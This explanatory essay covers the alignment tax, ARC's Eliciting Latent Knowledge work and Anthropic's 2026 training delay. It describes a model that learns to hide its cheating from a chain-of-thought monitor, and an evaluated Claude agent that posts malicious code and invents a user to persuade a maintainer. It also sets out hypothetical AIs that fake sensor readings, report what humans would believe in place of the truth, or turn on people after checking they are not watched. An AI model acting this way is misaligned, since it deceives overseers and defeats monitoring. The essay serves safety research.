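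Better training data removed most of this loss. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang and colleagues used only a thousand examples, chosen for quality, in which the model reasoned about a written safety policy. Safety scores rose by 40 per cent on average across four tests, while reasoning ability fell by 1.1 per cent across five. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) limited how much of the network the safety training could change, and reported that the model learned to refuse without any harm to its reasoning. Much of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured evidently came from using a crude method.

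### Why a small drop need not mean a small tax

These figures measure Christiano's tax only if the tuned model is aligned, and there are two reasons to doubt that it is.

The studies of reasoning models measured how much performance models lose when they are tuned to refuse harmful requests. Society may want such refusals very much, but refusal is a different property from intent alignment. If the operator wants instructions for making a weapon, a model that refuses is acting against the operator's wishes, however good its reasons. A model could also refuse every harmful request and still pursue a goal of its own when given a harmless one.

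The other reason is that a model can learn to satisfy the people or programs that judge it without adopting the goal they had in mind. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had a second model read its chain of thought and penalise any sign of an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to, so a test that looked only at its stated reasoning would have shown an improvement. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers accept a "monitorability tax", which means forgoing whatever they might gain by training the chain of thought directly, in order to keep it informative.

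Christiano helped invent the tuning method that InstructGPT made standard, but he does not regard it as a solution. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it a temporary band-aid at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, because training rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then invented a user to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Tuning may have lowered that model's test scores, but it had not made the model aligned.

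The measured loss may also not be a minimum for real alignment, since a method that worked might reduce performance less than a crude one that didn't. The scores therefore don't show how much performance alignment would sacrifice, and Christiano does not claim to know either. Introducing the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reported Christiano's view that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

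### Could the tax be negative?

Some researchers think that alignment will earn back what it costs. In their best early example, InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. An assistant that tries to do what its user asks is a better product than one that just continues the user's text, so a company would want to tune its model even if nobody there worried about alignment.

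OpenAI researchers used the phrase "negative alignment tax" in 2023 for a result on mathematics problems. Their paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared two models trained to recognise good solutions. One learned only from whether the final answer was right. The other learned from people's judgements of every step, a method called process supervision. Given many attempted solutions to each problem, the process-supervised model picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other model. Process supervision appeals to alignment researchers because it rewards reasoning that people have checked and endorsed. Here it also worked better, though it needed about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

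Similarly, in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training against a critic produced a model that was better at mathematics than one trained with an unaided judge. In 2024 Berg, Rosenblatt and others at the software company AE Studio argued more generally, in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, that several of the best-known alignment techniques had made models more capable and that researchers should look for more like them.

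On Christiano's definition, though, the tax cannot fall below zero, because he compares an aligned AI with the best AI that anyone could build. If an aligned design turns out to be the best of all, a careless developer could build it too, so the tax is zero. Suppose a raw model scores 60 on some test and a version tuned to be helpful scores 65. Measured against the raw model, the tuning has a tax of minus 5. But a careless company will tune its model too, and if it can reach 70 by rewarding results regardless of how the model gets them, the model that scores 65 has a tax of 5.

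The argument for a negative tax nevertheless implies that competition will spread some alignment techniques that improve models' behaviour, without any agreement or law. But customers will pay just as much for a model that only appears to follow instructions as for one that does, as long as nobody can tell the two apart. Commercial pressure therefore supports alignment work up to roughly the point where people can no longer tell the difference, which is where Christiano's worry begins.

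### How much tax the world can afford

Christiano accepts that society would pay something for alignment, but others would settle for considerably less than his strict criterion asks, for different reasons.

MIRI's researchers have been willing to accept an AI that can do only a narrow range of work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would take any powerful system that could carry out one decisive engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The task would have to be a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The system could be useless as a product, since its owner would need to use it only once. On this view, developers can accept a very large alignment tax in lost generality but only a small one in delay, because the narrow system has to be ready before a rival's dangerous one.

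Christiano rejected that plan in his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the search for a single pivotal act led to unrealistic ideas about the future and about what AI companies should do. He argued that aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and doing the profitable things that an unaligned AI would otherwise have done to gain power. But the last of these requires aligned AI to compete economically for years, so the alignment tax still has to be low. He has described his differences with MIRI as messy, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from 2019, notes that many of them had not been made precise. But this one has an identifiable crux, which is whether one developer will ever be far enough ahead to end the race with a single action, and Christiano expects the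 leaders to be close together.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a third position in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He would count the problem as solved if people built superintelligent agents, kept control of them and got most of the benefits. This doesn't require what he calls "fully competitive safety". A safe design could be noticeably worse than a reckless one and still be good enough to cure diseases and do research, as long as something prevents reckless developers from taking over in the meantime. Preventing that requires what he calls in other essays "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when it becomes too dangerous. Carlsmith is surely right that the definition of success should not include competitiveness. Christiano could agree and still insist on competitiveness as a research goal, because he doubts that anybody can count on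 restraint.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic provided a rare public example of a company accepting a delay as an alignment tax. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described several voluntary measures, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. He wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before it began, and that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would wait longer if necessary.

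Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects that included alignment. Only part of all this is an alignment tax in Christiano's sense, because protecting a model's weights from theft does not change what the model is trying to do. Amodei did not say how much of the six weeks was for security.

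Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, gave a median estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though they thought this slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic had postponed one training run while its other research continued.

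The forecasters expected more from a second measure. For an experimental period, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model for the same measure in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

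| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

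The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised. They also come from a single model of how AI research speeds itself up. Even so, they help distinguish what a company loses by taking a precaution from how much time the precaution gives everyone else. If research hardly slows, a product that reaches customers six weeks late may still lose sales, but the company gives up less of its technical lead than the length of the delay suggests. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had given up anything, since it might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers in those weeks.

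Amodei argues that a company can recover some of what it loses by adopting responsible practices. When new employees say they joined because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. If so, a precaution can attract talent and spread to rivals, which reduces the disadvantage of adopting it first. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a practice that helps a company hire may hurt its competitiveness much less than one that holds back its best model.

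He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Another commenter on the same post defended this position with rough odds. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast, and a 60 per cent chance when a less careful rival does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The arithmetic is correct, but any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

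By then Christiano was arguing for accepting a much larger alignment tax. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that at the Hinton Lectures he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped government intervention would make the true figure lower. A week later, on Patel's podcast, he said that slowing down in the middle of a rapid advance would be "very costly and painful", partly because the leading companies could not keep their work secret. If a company held back a powerful system for safety, a rival might steal the system or its methods and race ahead.

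He proposed that developers stop improving their training algorithms now and secure them first. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He admitted that few people shared his view, though he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. He said the security work would take months, possibly six to twelve.

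## How ARC used competitiveness to reject proposals

Before he argued for a pause, Christiano spent years looking for alignment methods efficient enough that developers would not have to choose between safety and speed. From 2021 he did this at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded. ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), came out that December and covers how developers could train an AI to tell people things it knows but they cannot see for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu required proposals to be competitive, so they rejected any that would cost much more than unaligned training, however safe it was.

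### The vault and the reporter

ARC's example is an AI operating a vault that holds a diamond, because the machinery protecting it is too complicated for a person to operate. The AI's predictor takes what the camera has seen so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People say which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos. This is a small version of Christiano's 2018 benchmark, and it can fail in the same way, because a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera also produces a video that looks very good to people.

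More cameras might help for a while, but the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. The owner could also refuse to use any AI whose plans people cannot understand. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because somebody else might build them anyway.

ARC hoped to use information already in the predictor. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens, its computation must somehow reflect the picture. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

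The reporter is hard to train because people can only mark its answers in cases they understand, and two very different reporters would get full marks in those cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when a theft is too clever for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the people marking the answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

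### Builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas on paper with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible case where the strategy would produce a bad reporter, and the builder can try to show that the case makes no sense. If the builder can't, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker's counterexample does not have to be likely. ARC's examples assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Nobody expects a real AI to reason this simply, but ARC still rejects a strategy that fails in this simple case. The breaker must, however, show that the model understood the question and gave a clearly wrong answer that it knew was wrong.

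Christiano and colleagues gave two main reasons for this worst-case standard. They feared a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought the standard would speed up research, since they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

In the report's formal statement of the problem, the developer starts with an unaligned model and must produce a modified one that can answer questions. Three of the four conditions on the new model concern competitiveness. It must take a similar amount of computing to train, run in a similar time, and do its original task about as well. The fourth condition concerns honesty and requires that the model never give an answer it clearly knows to be worse than another.

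ARC also limited what the reporter has to explain. In the discussion beneath the announcement *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra considered a thief who uses complicated new technology. Teaching people how the technology works might exceed the computing budget for training, but the reporter can still tell them that the diamond is no longer in the room.

### A proposal that costs too much

In one exchange in the report, competitiveness decides the outcome. The builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three others will miss it. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the answer wrong, so training should favour the direct translator.

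The breaker replies that the reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would do as well in training as an honest one. But it would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder now proposes to teach people such facts, using AI assistants to speed up science. Training the assistants safely is itself an alignment problem, but ARC assumed for the sake of argument that amplification or debate had solved it. Christiano had spent some time on possible obstacles to those methods, and now thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if the methods worked.

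The breaker answers that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. It keeps any adjustment that improves the predictions, whether or not a person could understand it. People doing science change their beliefs through arguments and experiments that they can follow. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compared a stronger version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The model that explains might well take far more computation to train.

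As a made-up example, suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of resources and teaching people everything it has learned would take 1,000. A developer who can spend only a little extra can teach people only part of it. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people possible within that budget will look perfect in training, but will miss any attack that depends on what those people weren't taught.

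A commenter in the discussion thread proposed rewarding the predictor for using human concepts, rather than improving people's understanding, so that researchers inspecting its network would find neurons that stand for diamonds, robbers and sensors. Cotra answered that the same counterexample applies, because the best predictor might be the incomprehensible one that unrestricted training finds. A developer who insisted on familiar concepts could then lose to one who did not.

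Christiano thought the proposal might work if interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, were good enough. But a reward for interesting neurons could produce neurons designed to look interesting. To show that the approach was competitive, someone would have to argue that for every alien model there is a comprehensible one that performs equally well.

Together, these standards are demanding, because the breaker only has to show that human-style science could be much less efficient than gradient descent, not that it is. ARC therefore set aside some proposals even though nobody knew how efficient they would be. According to the report, the builder could still win by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Cotra accepted that forcing the predictor to use human concepts might work in practice, if the loss of performance was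 not too big and developers coordinated to accept it. She said that MIRI was trying something similar in its visible thoughts project, but that ARC wanted a solution that did not need coordination.

### Where a developer may spend extra

Cotra's answer drew the obvious objection that the same reasoning would rule out every attempt to make the reporter honest. If making the predictor think like a human makes the AI too uncompetitive, these attempts should too, since they also push training away from a quick, simple human simulator towards something slower.

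In a comment collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Xu replied that the predictor and the reporter have very different costs. Developers train the predictor exactly as they would train the unaligned benchmark, then add the reporter to align it. Xu hoped that the reporter would cost perhaps 10 per cent as much as the predictor, in which case doubling its cost would add little to the total.

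| | Predictor | Reporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Reporter costs twice as much | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Predictor costs ten times as much | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

A rival who ignores alignment uses 100 units of resources. Doubling the resources needed for the reporter raises the developer's overhead from 10 to 20 per cent, while the more demanding predictor raises it to 910 per cent. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, and Xu feared something worse. Discussing a different alignment proposal, Xu compared the likely gap in efficiency to the gap between support vector machines, an older kind of machine learning, and modern training by gradient descent. Extra computing would not easily make up for that. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with Xu in that discussion. He did not expect competition to be so fierce and thought an inefficient aligned system might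 do well enough.

The accounting explains why ARC concentrated on the reporter, but the 10 per cent overhead is only a hope. A fixed 10 per cent overhead would also fail Christiano's stricter 2017 test at any scale. In the 2021 report, ARC asks for "only a small amount more computation" than the unaligned benchmark uses, and says in a footnote that the extra would ideally grow more slowly than the benchmark's computation. So the strict test was still the ideal, but in practice ARC would consider a solution with a modest constant overhead.

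An honest reporter might not even stay at 10 per cent, because it has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and that translation could become more complicated as the predictor grows. For example, it is harder to work out how many people are in a room from a predictor that models atoms than from one that models solid objects. ARC had some reason to hope the translation would not outgrow the predictor, because the reporter only needs to recover knowledge the predictor is using.

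### How much of the difficulty comes from cost

An honest reporter that needs little computing is no use if training produces a dishonest one instead. One of the builder's later strategies is to penalise reporters that use a lot of computing, because looking up the predictor's answer should take less work than simulating a person. The breaker replies that translation may come to need more computing while simulating a person needs the same amount. Suppose the human simulator always uses 10 units of computing and the translator uses 5 per cent as much as the predictor. If the predictor uses 100 units, the translator uses 5 and the penalty favours it. If the predictor uses 1,000, the translator uses 50 and the penalty favours the human simulator. A company would accept an overhead of 5 per cent, so a bigger budget wouldn't solve the problem.

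Most of the report's counterexamples are like this. It considers nine strategies, and only the proposal to teach people with AI assistants fails directly because it takes too many resources. Another strategy, imitative generalisation, tries to avoid this by searching for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. It fails because the best picture may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond. The last five strategies add various penalties meant to make training favour the direct translator, and in each case the breaker describes a human simulator that could do better.

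Readers asked ARC whether the problem would be solved if efficiency did not matter. The question seems natural, because the counterexample to AI-assisted science shows only that the strategy is inefficient. Christiano guessed that the strategy would still fail without a lot more work, though he admitted that the counterexamples became weirder and were "a bit of a mess". People would still have only a finite set of training examples. He was also unsure that people and their assistants would eventually work out all the science, however long they deliberated. Even if the deliberation went well, he expected goal-pursuing processes inside the AI to overtake it, and he did not know how to prevent this without at least a weaker form of competitiveness.

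That last point is a reason to require competitiveness even if a developer has no rivals. If the people supervising an AI understand much less than it does, they may be unable to tell when it is deceiving them.

Another reader asked for an example of a strategy that works but sacrifices too much capability. Christiano suggested training the AI to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen. People could still use debate and AI-assisted science to improve their predictions, but the AI could not go beyond the best understanding they reached. For an AI with superhuman abilities, he knew of no solution that was "merely very computationally expensive". He thought finding one would be major progress and would probably mean researchers were most of the way to a full solution.

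If he is right, relaxing the limit on computing would not have made ARC's search succeed, because researchers had no safe method for building superhuman AI, even one that needed much more computing. The criterion does, however, exclude AI limited to what people can come to understand. Such AI might be good enough in the world Carlsmith describes, where something restrains reckless developers, but ARC was preparing for a world without that restraint.

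### After the report

Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC could award a prize for a promising idea even if it didn't think the idea solved the problem, and no entry solved it. About nine months into the work, Xu still described progress as rapid and thought ARC was on track either to make significant progress towards a solution or to understand clearly why the problem was hard. One reader who later reviewed the report believed the problem was still open.

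ARC then turned to a more mathematical question, which it considered central to eliciting latent knowledge. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is about estimating quantities by treating their parts as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. If two safety devices each fail once in a thousand days, a first estimate is that both fail on the same day once in a million days. If the devices turn out to share a power supply, the estimate should be raised.

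ARC hoped to apply such reasoning to the chance that a neural network will do something catastrophic. Running the network on sample inputs is a poor way to measure rare failures. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 runs have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. ARC wanted to estimate the probability from the network's internal workings instead. A separate detector, probably built partly from neural networks, would define what counts as a catastrophe. Xu thought it might be enough for the detector to have a one in a million chance of catching any particular catastrophe.

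The technique resembles existing work that proves limits on how a network can respond to small changes in its input. Xu thought the main difference was ARC's willingness to accept a best guess in place of a proof. In posts from 2025 and 2026, ARC has also aimed to estimate a model's behaviour using no more compute than sampling from it would take. Sampling is the benchmark because a developer could do it anyway.

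Rohin Shah doubted that this would work. He thought an accurate estimate would require something like understanding the input, whereas ARC wanted to produce it with a fixed algorithm, without the flexible intelligence of a person or a language model. He imagined an AI that plans to turn on people once someone factors a particular very large number, and that runs several checks to make sure nobody is tricking it. If there are ten checks and each passes on one input in ten, an estimate that treats them as independent would put the chance of all ten passing at one in ten billion. But if they always pass together, because the number really has been factored, the true chance is one in ten, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion.

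Estimates can also be too high. Shah's example was a model that will invent fake instructions for a biological weapon in a science-fiction story but never gives real ones. A method that cannot tell fake instructions from real ones will report a serious danger. If developers then train the model until the estimate falls, they may remove its ability to write harmless fiction along with the danger, which is a small alignment tax. Shah did not think he had shown the project was impossible, since gradient descent is also a fixed algorithm and it produced the model's understanding.

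Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, doubted that the approach would extend from a single pass through a network to a model that writes a long chain of reasoning. Such a model chooses one word at a time, and these abrupt choices are hard to analyse mathematically. Xu thought that estimating risk for a single pass was probably already so hard that extending the approach to long reasoning would add less difficulty than Roger feared.

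Xu thought it "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". As a fallback, ARC might learn part of what it needed from experiments and use its algorithms only for the final estimate. Xu still spent most working hours on ARC's agenda, but urged many alignment researchers to move to AI control, which tries to prevent disaster even if the AI is not aligned. Xu guessed that the field should divide its effort about equally between alignment and control.
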